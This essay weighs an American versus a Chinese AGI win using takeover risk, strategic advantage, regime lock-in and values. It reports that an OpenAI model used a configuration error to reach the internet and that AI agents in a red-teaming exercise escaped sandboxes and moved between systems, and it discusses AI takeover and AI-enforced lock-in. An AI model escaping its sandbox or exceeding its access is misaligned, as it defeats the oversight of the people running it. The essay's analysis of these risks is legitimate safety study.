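A longer American lead lowers p_U only if American developers use some of it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train an AI system unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

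The change supports the idea that leads matter, since a company known for caution made its willingness to pause depend on how far ahead it was. But it also makes the benefit of a national lead look less reliable, because a company can lose its lead to a competitor in San Francisco as easily as to one in Beijing, and a company that is ahead still has to choose to pause.

A few months later, companies did begin to slow down. Heath reported that OpenAI had paused some of its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) called for slower progress across the industry so that work on reducing risks could keep up.

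That same month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found ways to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI then fixed those flaws.

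Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. It put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable.

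The 11-day pause equals about 6 per cent of a six-month lead over China, and the six-week pause about 23 per cent. Each pause used up at most that share of the lead, provided Chinese companies gained no more than a day for each day of delay. The loss could have been smaller because companies can carry on with other work during a pause, and Chinese developers have fewer new American models to learn from if the pause delays a release.

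Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that Anthropic kept releasing products throughout the autumn and that no outsider could check when it had originally planned to start training. Its author still believes that Anthropic delayed something. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement could have legal consequences. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the day the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

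It is harder to tell whether being ahead of China had anything to do with these pauses. OpenAI acted after its systems had escaped and broken into other people's computers, which gave it legal and commercial reasons to stop regardless of what China was doing. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of a link, because no incident forced it. Its decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June is also better evidence. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later said that Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months by doing this.

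Not all of this time went towards preventing a takeover. Better security around a model's weights makes them harder to steal, which both protects a lead and reduces risk. Moving researchers from making models more capable to making them safer might do more, even without a pause. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic was doing this too.

Fear of China does seem to limit how far companies are willing to slow down. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also wants Congress to make every frontier company wait, for 60 to 90 days according to Tech Trenches. If all American companies had to wait, none would lose ground to another. The lead over China would then become the main limit on how long they could wait, so a national lead would be worth more than it is now.

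Chinese companies have not had a lead, so the lack of a similar record in China is almost no evidence of how they would use one.

### Turning the evidence into p_U and p_C

This evidence doesn't produce probabilities by itself, but it helps in choosing them. The table gives illustrative takeover risks for four kinds of win.

| | Long lead | Narrow lead |
|---|---|---|
| America wins | 28% | 34% |
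| China wins | 32% | 38% |

A narrow lead adds six percentage points to the takeover risk, whichever country holds it. Two of those points come from lost time, as in the example of the nine-month lead, and four come from haste. A Chinese win adds four points whether the lead is narrow or wide. This assumes that weaker safety practice and suppressed warnings raise the risk more than the party's greater willingness to stop a project lowers it.

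Suppose the lead is narrow in half of American wins and in nine in ten Chinese wins. Then p_U is 31 per cent and p_C is 37.4 per cent. Of the 6.4-point difference, 4 points come from which country wins and 2.4 come from narrow leads being more common when China wins.

Someone convinced by Shih's argument might put the risk of takeover four points lower for a Chinese win at either length of lead. That would lower p_C to 29.4 per cent, only 1.6 points below p_U, because a Chinese win would still be more likely to be narrow.

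The four-point estimate for the effect of nationality is the hardest to defend. Refusal rates have little to do with takeover, and nobody has seen either government deal with a system it could not control, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. There is better reason to think that a close race raises the risk, but companies have used only small parts of their leads so far, so a very large estimate for that effect is also hard to justify. The ten-point gap in the earlier examples would require a nationality effect of 7.6 points, nearly double the figure in the table, if the effect of a close race stayed the same.

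## Judging whether the winner would control the long-run future

Besides the takeover risks, the only input that could favour one country is v, the value of a Chinese-led future. But v can be far from 1 only if the winner gains and keeps a good deal of control over the world. If China built AGI first but the two countries were equally powerful again ten years later, the far future would probably be about as good as it would have been after an American win.

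Complete control would require a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and military superiority to dominate every rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, says that Silicon Valley's views on AI made more sense to him after he learned the term.

### From a lead to military superiority

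A six-month lead would not normally let one great power dominate another. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that after AGI even a small lead could soon become a decisive advantage, because AI could do AI research. If automation made research ten times faster, a leader six months ahead would make five years' worth of progress, at today's pace, before its rival automated research too.

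The leader might then use its AI to cripple the follower's military command through cyberattacks, or to design weapons that the follower could not counter. But it would have to act quickly, because the follower's research would also speed up once the follower reached the same point. The leader would also have to be willing to use its advantage. America was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. That may have been restraint, or it may have been because America had few bombs and the Soviet army was strong.

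Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute thinks the Second World War would surely have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the atomic bomb first. He thinks it is less clear that being second, third or fourth to get the bomb made as much difference in the Cold War.

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to conquest. A country that is far behind in AI can still threaten to destroy its enemy's cities, and the enemy would have to stop nearly every missile to be safe. An attack that disabled 99 per cent of an arsenal of 600 warheads would leave six. A superintelligence might find hidden submarines, break into launch systems or build missile defences that work, but the leading country would have to risk its cities on these methods without being able to test them realistically. The weaker country might also threaten to strike before its rival's advantage was complete.

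### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might be able to dominate without fighting anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether the leader in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without breaking international norms.

Ordinary growth doesn't have this effect. If America's economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow at the same steady rate, it will still be eight times the size in a hundred years. Davidson thinks AGI could change this because a country could spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for more workers. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. In his simple model, an economy of size Y₀ grows after t years to

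Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times the size of the economy, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Take two economies of size 60 and 40 that don't trade. By the time the larger one has grown tenfold, the smaller one has grown only two and a half times, and the larger one's share of the total has risen from 60 to 86 per cent. When the larger one has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98 per cent.

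Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. Even if it does, trade could stop one country from pulling ahead, because countries that trade extensively grow more like a single large economy. America produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

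AI could raise America's share of world output above half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take America to about 70 per cent. He thinks China could also pass 50 per cent if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-up. America and its allies together already produce more than half.

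No country makes everything it needs, so breaking off trade would be expensive. America would have to reinvent many things, including the machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for producing advanced chips. But if the break cut every country's output to a third, America's share of world output would stay the same, and very fast growth would soon make up the loss. A government might think permanent economic dominance was worth a few bad months.

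Davidson finds copying a more convincing objection. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. An American system might show a German factory how to build advanced robots, which would then build the next generation in Germany. Washington could ban such sales, but the companies would lose much of their revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors.

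Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. He thinks such an effort would most likely come from America and its allies, if they extended today's export controls on chips. A small group that had seized power in America might also try. The allies would have some reason to hesitate, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology might reassure them.

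A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the LessWrong version of Davidson's essay, expected copying to become much harder once AIs did the research. No human would know the important secrets or be able to leak them, and spies would find it hard to get jobs in a company staffed by AIs. This is a good reply about research secrets, but it applies less to robots and chips already sold abroad, which a rival can take apart.

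China's factories might matter more here than its place in the AI rankings. Davidson expects AI labour to be most valuable when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, and China is far ahead in factory robots. Wang thinks China might do better than America once computing power is no longer the main bottleneck. A shortage of factories could hold back an American lead in software, a problem China would not face. A six-month Chinese lead might therefore be more likely to bring dominance than an equally long American one, although any Chinese lead would probably be shorter.

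A decisive strategic advantage looks possible but far from certain after a lead of several months. MacAskill expects one country or alliance to become much more powerful than all the others. Davidson is unsure whether copying would prevent this, and he deliberately leaves out the possibility of other countries going to war to avoid being outgrown.

### What China might do with the advantage

Warnings about a Chinese win often run together three different fears:

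- China would conquer other countries or take control of their governments.
- China's wealth and prestige would lead other countries to adopt its political system, as America's have done for the American system.
- The CCP would become impossible to overthrow in China.

Only conquest requires a decisive strategic advantage. Winning by prestige would be slower and easier to reverse, because a country that copies China's institutions can later abandon them. China's influence would be harder to reverse if it sold friendly dictators mass surveillance tools and they used them to stay in power.

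If AI made the CCP impossible to overthrow, the Chinese people, about a sixth of humanity, would be the most directly affected. But this is a weak reason to want an American win unless America would use its advantage to bring down the Chinese government. If America left China alone, the CCP could probably build or copy what it needed to entrench itself, even if America had reached AGI first. Anyone who wants America to overthrow the CCP should count the risk of war as part of an American win.

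Conquest would affect the far future most, and people disagree about whether China would attempt it. Those who doubt it point out that China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first and has one acknowledged military base overseas, while America has hundreds. China spends about 1.7 per cent of its national income on its armed forces, and America spends about 3.4 per cent. China has also settled most of its land border disputes by compromise, often accepting the smaller share of the disputed land. Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, thought that Americans felt obliged to spread their values everywhere, while China did not claim that its institutions were relevant outside China.

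Some go further and say that China has never attacked a country it doesn't border, although a Ming dynasty fleet fought in Sri Lanka in the 15th century. Even without that exception, the claim would offer little reassurance, because a country can conquer a great deal by attacking one neighbour after another. Since 1949 China has fought in the Korean War and against India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam, though its last war, the one with Vietnam, was in 1979.

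Taiwan is the most disputed case. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. But Chinese leaders regard it as an issue left unresolved by their civil war, and Wang notes that they wanted it for about 70 years before anyone talked about AI. An invasion would be terrible for the Taiwanese and would endanger much of the world's chip supply, but it would be weaker evidence that China wanted to rule Japan or Brazil.

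A bigger problem with China's record is that China has had little opportunity to behave differently. It had a weak navy for most of this period and was getting rich through trade, so restraint was in its interest whatever its leaders wanted. In 1895 the United States had a tiny army and appeared to keep to its own side of the ocean, but three years later it took the Philippines from Spain.

The record is therefore some evidence that China wouldn't attempt conquest while it still has powerful rivals, but much weaker evidence about what it would do without them. The same is true of America, which has fought more wars far from home since 1945 than China has. Nobody has seen how either government behaves with a decisive strategic advantage. A country in that position might already have so much that it would lose almost nothing by leaving others alone.

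### Dividing up space

Winning could still matter even if neither country ever dominated the other. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would be far richer than one that stayed on Earth. MacAskill estimates that sending small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the galaxies beyond it, would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely.

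In this case, winning changes each country's share. Suppose the winner gets 60 per cent of the available resources and the loser gets 40 per cent, and a region is worth 0.6 times as much under Chinese control as under American control. If full American control is worth 1, the future is worth 0.84 after an American win (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6) and 0.76 after a Chinese one (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6), a difference of 0.08. A 20 per cent chance of controlling everything would make the same difference, since full American control is worth 0.4 more than full Chinese control, and 20 per cent of 0.4 is 0.08.

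It is unclear how much winning the AI race would change each country's share of resources in space. Davidson considers it plausible that the first country into space could take nearly everything, but also that a country with 60 per cent of world output would get 60 per cent of the new resources, because its rivals would resist if it tried to take more. Even a proportional split could make a temporary economic lead permanent. Auctioning the resources would favour whichever country was richest at the time, while allocating them first come, first served would favour whichever had the best rockets. Under either rule, most countries could end up with almost nothing, whichever superpower was ahead.

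The calculation above also assumes that twice as many stars are twice as valuable. Someone who thinks a flourishing civilisation needs only a small part of the galaxy would care less about the shares, and might care much more about whether people in every region had decent lives and could leave.

### How obedient AI could preserve a regime

Dominance has never lasted, because rulers die, their successors want different things, soldiers refuse orders and rivals catch up. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove all these causes. They think AGI would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue almost any goal for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

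The first change would probably be in who enforces the regime's orders. Amodei has argued that obedient AI would carry out cruel orders that people might refuse. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he identifies four tools an autocracy could use on its citizens: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda aimed at each person over years, and AI that advises on strategy.

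Surveillance might not be very expensive. Finnveden and colleagues note that in 2022 it cost about ten dollars an hour to rent hardware that probably does at least as much computing as a human brain. If a human-level AI could run on it, watching one person around the clock would cost nearly 90,000 dollars a year. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, which could happen within a decade or two, the cost would fall below 900 dollars. A regime with no serious rivals would mainly have to stop people from building powerful weapons, forming a rival power or leaving for space, so it would not need to watch everyone so closely.

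A regime also needs a way to preserve its goals. Written laws do this badly, because later generations interpret them to suit themselves. An AGI could store a detailed understanding of the founders' goals and apply it to cases the founders never imagined. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask what they meant by the American constitution.

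Copies would protect this stored mind from accidents. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and the regime compares five copies and repairs any that disagree with the majority, the chance that most of them are corrupted in the same year is about one in 100,000. More copies would reduce it further. This only works if the failures are independent, so the regime would keep the copies far apart, and eventually on different planets.

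An AI's goals might still change as it learns from experience. To prevent this, a regime could regularly restart its AIs from the original version. If an AI needed long experience to do its job, fresh copies could check its decisions. A regime that was very afraid of change could ban the study of philosophy or stop technological progress altogether.

Rulers might not have to die. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. A regime might also design later generations of people or AIs to approve of it, so that nobody would want to rebel and it could do without secret police.

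A regime would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a government that is secure for ten years uses that time to secure itself for another 20, and then for another 40. Even a very stable regime would eventually fall if its risk of losing power stayed the same from one period to the next. But if the risk is 10 per cent in the first period and halves in each later one, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

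The same methods could preserve things most people would want to keep, such as elections or a ban on torture. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good for an institution to change only through a few accepted processes, such as voting and moral reflection. An American win could lock in either a constitution that citizens could still amend or the rule of whoever controlled the AI.

All of this requires AI that reliably does what the regime wants, which nobody yet knows how to build. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant regime would find this easier than companies do today, because it could make do with human-level AI and would have no competitors forcing it to hurry. If the regime failed, the likely result would be AI takeover rather than a return to ordinary politics.

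### Why control might not last

*AGI and Lock-in* is mainly about what would be possible and says much less about what people would choose to do. It argues fairly confidently that information could be stored and rivals suppressed, but less confidently that an AI's values could be kept the same while it learns. Karnofsky's case for the importance of this century relies partly on lock-in. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, he calls lock-in one of his weakest points and his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

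AI enforcers seem to matter more to lock-in than long-lived rulers do. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, and ending ageing would make succession rarer. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power in other ways, so a ruler who stopped ageing would still face threats from colleagues, crowds and foreign armies, which AI enforcers would help to counter.

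A dictator with a very long life and superintelligent advisers might also come to regret what he had done, or get bored and give up power. MacAskill allows for this, but thinks a dictator is less likely than a free society to reconsider his values, since no one can make him listen to an opposing argument. People who seize power are also more likely than most to be cruel.

Which country won would matter less if most people would reach similar values after enough thought, and if the winning country's rulers kept thinking. In a thousand years, an American-led civilisation and a Chinese-led one might then resemble each other more than either resembled its own beginnings. Finnveden and colleagues regard this convergence as possible. Relying on it seems optimistic, given how long people have disagreed about religion and politics. A ruler who feared where discussion would lead could also prevent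 it.

Rivals could also keep the winner from controlling the long-run future. Unless the winner has a decisive strategic advantage, other countries will have AI of their own and can demand a say. They might bargain for guarantees in a treaty enforced by jointly designed AIs, so that neither side had to trust the other. Such a treaty could last a very long time, but it would lock in a compromise rather than the winner's preferences. The terms would probably reflect how strong each side was when they were negotiated, so winning would still bring some advantage.

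The winner can also matter even if its control is incomplete or later passes to someone else. MacAskill thinks the government of a dominant America or China might change dramatically over time, but the far future could still depend on which of the two had been dominant. He guesses that events this century will resolve about a third of the uncertainty about how good the future will be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. That estimate covers every kind of lasting change, from coups to the settlement of space, so the effect of an American rather than a Chinese win could be only a small part of it.

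### What a 20 per cent chance does to the stakes

Suppose a Chinese win has a 40 per cent chance of making China dominant, and Chinese dominance has a 50 per cent chance of lasting. A Chinese win then has a 20 per cent chance of bringing lasting control. If a future under that control is again worth 0.6 and every other outcome is worth 1, v is 0.92, compared with 0.6 if lasting control were certain. The loss from a Chinese win is 0.08 instead of 0.4, and the future-quality stake is also a fifth as large.

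The table shows how this affects the comparison with takeover risk. The takeover risks are the earlier illustrative figures of 31 per cent after an American win and 37.4 per cent after a Chinese one, and a future run by misaligned AI again counts as worth nothing.

| Chance of lasting Chinese control | v | Future-quality stake | Takeover stake | Future quality's share of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
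| 100% | 0.60 | 0.263 | 0.051 | 84% |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.132 | 0.058 | 70% |
| 20% | 0.92 | 0.053 | 0.061 | 46% |
| 5% | 0.98 | 0.013 | 0.063 | 17% |

With these inputs, the two stakes are equal when the chance of lasting control is about 23 per cent. Anyone would struggle to defend an estimate precise enough to fall clearly above or below that figure.

A person who cares mainly about the next few decades should put the winner's chance of control higher, closer to 40 per cent than 20. Thirty years of Chinese dominance would cover most of the period she cares about, so it would hardly matter to her whether it lasted another million years. However, much less would be at stake overall.

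The answer depends just as much on how bad Chinese control would be. If a future under lasting Chinese control were worth 0.1 instead of 0.6, a 20 per cent chance of it would make future quality account for about two-thirds of the difference between an American and a Chinese win.

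## Comparing an American-led future with a Chinese-led one

Nobody can measure how good a future under lasting Chinese control would be, and it is easy to favour whichever country feels more familiar.

In *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, Oscar Delaney worried that he might support America only because he has many American friends and Australia is culturally closer to America than to China. He decided that he had better reasons, though unusual ones. He thinks most people might live fairly well under the CCP, but that the future would still lose most of its possible value.

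### Everyday life under a permanent CCP

People who fear a Chinese-led future often point to the persecution of Uyghurs and Tibetans. Delaney calls this persecution deeply tragic but doubts that it would much affect a total taken over trillions of future people. Most of those people would probably be culturally Han Chinese, because the Chinese Communist Party might assimilate minorities by force or send few of them into space.

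This reasoning is uncomfortable, since the total looks better partly because the victims' cultures have disappeared. The persecution is also evidence of how the party treats groups that stand in its way, and the future could contain new ones, of which digital minds might be the largest.

Delaney also argues that governments police speech partly because they are afraid. If everyone knew that nobody could overthrow the CCP, its leaders would have less to fear from a protest. Small drones could stop anyone who turned violent, so the state would have less need to control what people thought. This has some precedent, since the average Chinese citizen has far more freedom now than under Mao, possibly in part because of better surveillance and rising incomes.

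But Delaney admits that authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed even when secure, and that free speech is worth less if it can't change anything. He tentatively expects a little more personal freedom than China allows today.

Governments may interfere in people's lives because they think it is good for them, as well as out of fear. In *May I join this diaspora dissent community lol*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a Chinese machine-learning practitioner active in dissident circles abroad describes China's Zero-COVID policy as a first taste of life under a government with AGI. The party presented the policy's lockdowns as protecting people. Xi Jinping has also restricted video games and boy bands, apparently because he thinks hardship builds character. Leaders with these motives might interfere just as much once they had nothing to fear.

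Poverty seems a smaller worry. Central planners have usually done worse than markets because they couldn't process enough information about what people needed. Delaney thinks a superintelligence might be able to, or might at least avoid a disaster like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise China rapidly.

### Whether a pleasant future is good enough

Delaney's main objection to a CCP-led future is that the best futures may depend on moral ideas nobody has had yet. Over the past few centuries, people have come to take more account of peasants, women, ethnic minorities, animals and future generations. His impression is that most of these changes began in the West and reached China later, if at all. He expects power in a CCP-led future to stay with one or a few leaders, who would be less open to strange new ideas than a liberal society.

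He thinks this matters whether or not there is an objective moral truth. If there is one, it probably seems strange by the standards of every current ideology, and people who can argue freely have a better chance of finding it. If there isn't, a process that includes many points of view should still lead to a future that more people would endorse.

The size of this loss would depend on how much better the best futures are than a merely pleasant one. Suppose a great future is worth 100 and a pleasant one is worth 5. Suppose an American-led civilisation has a 10 per cent chance of reaching the great future, a Chinese-led one has a 4 per cent chance, and each otherwise reaches the pleasant one. Their expected values are then 14.5 and 8.8, so lasting Chinese control is worth 61 per cent as much as American leadership. If the pleasant future were worth a fifth less under the CCP, that figure would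 fall only to 54 per cent.

Someone else might think health, comfort and safety are most of what matters, and rate the pleasant future at 80. With the same chances of a great future, lasting Chinese control is then worth 0.985. But if the CCP made life a fifth less pleasant, the figure would fall to 0.80. The first person should care mostly about whether the CCP would allow new moral ideas, and the second mostly about how it would treat people day to day.

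Delaney's case for Western moral progress is partly circular, since one of his points is that the ethical schools he agrees with, such as utilitarianism and longtermism, are more prominent in the West. A reader replied that doctrines he presumably dislikes, such as eternal divine punishment, are more prominent there too. The West also produced fascism and Marxism. China's Mohists judged actions by their consequences more than two thousand years before the utilitarians, and Buddhists cared about animals long before many Western philosophers did.

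Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives another reason for caution. People with modern Western values will naturally think that history has been moving in the right direction, because it has moved towards their values. If China had industrialised first, modern values might have been less individualistic, and people would probably have called that progress too.

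Taiwan makes it harder to blame Chinese culture for the CCP's faults. It shares much of the mainland's heritage, yet Delaney judges it far more liberal, more pluralistic and better at moral and institutional innovation. A commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* points out that the military ran the island for some forty years. Taiwan has since become a democracy, so an authoritarian Chinese government can give way to a democratic one. The mainland's might too, unless it used AI to prevent such a change.

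### Whether both countries would reach the same values

Chinese and American leaders might still end up with the same values after enough reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse found that a surprising number of people who read their drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what makes a future valuable and then creating it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that moral reflection would lead people to the same values. People today widely agree that health and wealth are valuable, partly because these help with almost any goal. Once everyone had as much of them as they could use, people would turn to whatever they valued for its own sake. Someone who wanted the most intense pleasure possible and someone who wanted people's preferences fulfilled might then build very different worlds. They compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who set out from the same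 spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after 100 miles.

Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad logic, but people would still start from different values. A ruler could also choose advisers who never questioned his basic outlook, as politicians often do now. Even if there is a moral truth, he might find it so alien that he would refuse to act on it. If there is no moral truth, nothing would lead people with different values to the same answer.

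All this applies to Americans too, so it is no reason to expect an American-led civilisation to find the best future by itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade between people with different values. For instance, people with fairly ordinary values might take the Milky Way and utilitarians the other galaxies, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted.

This kind of trade works only if people with good values have something to offer, which is unlikely if only a few people hold power. Suppose one person in a thousand would reflect well and act on the result. The CCP's top body, the Politburo Standing Committee, has seven members. If seven people chosen at random held all the power, there would be a 0.7 per cent chance that at least one of them would do this. With 5,000 people, the chance would be over 99 per cent. Real leaders aren't chosen at random, and one good person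 among 5,000 couldn't get much through trade. Still, the calculation suggests that the number of people who share power matters more than their nationality, and that a lone American who seized control would be a worse bet than the seven Chinese leaders.

A pluralistic future is in one way more dangerous than one with a single ruler, who would have nobody left to threaten. A group that didn't care about animals could threaten to torture vast numbers of them unless a group that did care gave up some of its resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that carrying out such threats could destroy most of the future's value or even make the future worse than extinction.

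### Concern for animals and strangers

Delaney thinks Western countries are more likely to extend moral concern to animals, and perhaps later to digital minds. This could matter a great deal if such beings far outnumbered humans.

The evidence for a Western advantage is mixed. Delaney himself calls American factory farming awful. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, factory farms didn't exist in 1900 but were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year by 2025. Much of that growth happened while America was the world's leading power. Defenders of China's record say that about 14 per cent of Chinese people are vegetarian, compared with about 4 per cent of Americans, and that the average Chinese person eats less meat. These differences may reflect price and habit more than concern for animals.

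It may be more important that American campaigners can organise openly against factory farming. But even a free society may overlook beings that can't speak for themselves. Workers, women and ethnic minorities won rights partly by protesting and going on strike. Chickens can't do that, and a company could design digital minds that never complain.

Delaney also mentions that China came last of 24 large countries in charitable giving, with donations worth 0.03 per cent of national income, compared with 1.44 per cent in the United States. He doesn't put much weight on this, probably rightly. Kindness can't explain most of a 48-fold difference, since the two countries differ so much in wealth, tax rules and how freely charities can operate, and help within families doesn't count as a donation.

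### A survey about eternal punishment

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* provides more alarming evidence from a survey of adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia about punishment that never ends. A ruler with advanced AI might be able to inflict such punishment, for example on digital minds.

Participants said how far they agreed with three statements. One was that if hell didn't exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". The other two supported a system that would make deserving people feel unbearable pain forever. To find people who seemed to mean it, the researchers counted only those who also chose "forever" when asked how long the worst people should suffer, and who thought at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved this.

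About 16 to 19 per cent of the Chinese respondents met this test, depending on the statement, compared with about 10 to 14 per cent of the Americans. On the statement about hell, 11 to 14 per cent met it in America, Britain and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 per cent in China, Turkey and Saudi Arabia. The Chinese result is surprising because most people in China are atheists or agnostics.

These figures cover only 1,084 of the 3,082 participants. The researchers removed anyone who failed either of two attention checks, didn't claim to have answered with complete honesty or gave an impossible age. They also removed people who clearly contradicted themselves, as someone would by saying that 80 per cent of humanity deserved an extremely happy life and 70 per cent deserved eternal pain.

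One reader still suspected careless answers, because a table appeared to show that a quarter of Chinese respondents thought at least 58 per cent of humanity deserved eternal pain. One of the researchers explained that the table included people they had later removed, and that the correct figure was 10 per cent of humanity. The reader replied that such a large change suggested that Chinese participants had been less careful, and that the remaining answers might be less reliable too.

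Random clicking can't easily explain the result. A random clicker would have a three-in-seven chance of agreeing with a statement and a one-in-11 chance of choosing "forever", so would pass the test only about 4 per cent of the time. People who tend to agree with whatever a survey says are a bigger problem. Before the researchers applied the stricter test, 51 to 57 per cent of respondents in the four non-Western countries agreed that people should create hell, compared with 18 to 20 per cent in America and Britain.

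The researchers also recruited these American and British samples through one website, Prolific, and the samples from the four non-Western countries through another, Positly. Of the Americans from Prolific, 39 per cent were atheists or agnostics. In a separate American group from Positly, the share was about 14 per cent, much closer to the national figure. Some of the apparent difference between China and America could therefore come from the use of different websites.

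The samples were also small, averaging about 180 respondents in each of the six countries. At that size, a gap of five percentage points between two countries has a margin of error of about eight points. The survey is decent evidence that a disturbing minority in several countries will endorse eternal torture on a questionnaire, but weak evidence that this minority is larger in China than in America.

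An older study, *Capital Punishment Views in China and the United States*, surveyed 524 students at one Chinese university and 484 at one in the American Midwest. The Americans were more likely to believe in "eye for an eye" retribution, but less willing to let society or the government take revenge on violent criminals. Belief in retribution was the best predictor of the American students' views on the death penalty, while belief in deterrence was the best predictor for the Chinese students. Students at two universities can't represent two countries, but these results don't support the idea that Chinese people are generally more vengeful.

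Public opinion may not matter much if a few people control the future. In the six-country survey, people who wanted to create hell also tended to score higher on sadism and signs of fanaticism, though the correlations were modest (roughly 0.25 to 0.37). The more important question is therefore which country is more likely to put a sadist or a fanatic in charge with nobody able to stop him.

Even a small difference in that chance would matter. If a future of mass torture is ten times as bad as an American-led future is good, its value is −10. One extra percentage point of risk of such a future under Chinese control would then lower the value of a Chinese-led future from 0.61 to about 0.50. An extra point of risk under American leadership would lower the value of an American-led future by a similar amount.

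### What the AI itself might value

If rulers leave many decisions to their AI, the AI's values could matter as much as their own. Today's Chinese and American models have a lot in common because developers in both countries train them on much of the same text. One commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* notes that Chinese models often produce text with Western-sounding attitudes.

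The obvious differences between American and Chinese models are on subjects where developers have shaped the answers. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* reports that DeepSeek's model, when asked about the Tiananmen Square protests, claimed to have no verified information. The piece compares this to American models refusing to explain how to make methamphetamine. It adds that American models reliably give both sides when asked whether Israel has committed genocide in Gaza, an answer that people on each side may see as propaganda.

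The comparison is limited because the Chinese government requires censorship, while an American company can choose a different policy. But a ban on a few subjects is poor evidence of how a superintelligence would run a civilisation. If the AI is obedient, its owners' wishes will matter more than attitudes it learned from the internet.

### Who would share the wealth

Some people expect a Chinese-led future to be fairer. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion argues that American productivity has grown for 50 years while workers' wages have stagnated, and expects billionaires to keep most of what AGI produces. The commenter thinks China has its capitalists under control and would share more of the wealth, and considers fair division at least 100 times as important as American-style free speech.

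Another commenter replies that Xi's record is mixed. He has campaigned against inequality and corruption, but he opposes what he calls "welfarism", which he thinks makes people lazy. In recessions his government has preferred subsidising strategic industries to giving households money. This might or might not change if AGI made welfare cheap.

The same commenter thinks America is more likely to change course. If AI took most people's jobs, voters could elect a government that paid everyone a basic income while still calling itself capitalist, much as China adopted markets after Mao while still calling itself socialist. This could happen only if elections still worked after AGI arrived.

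Otherwise, people might have to rely on the generosity of whoever owned the AI. The commenter is encouraged that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has long supported a basic income, and that Amodei hopes AI will cure diseases and help poor countries develop. But promises are easy to make, and today's billionaires are not very generous. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires own about 16 trillion dollars, which would earn 800 billion dollars a year at a real return of 5 per cent. Billionaires give away about 50 billion dollars a year, or 6 per cent of that income.

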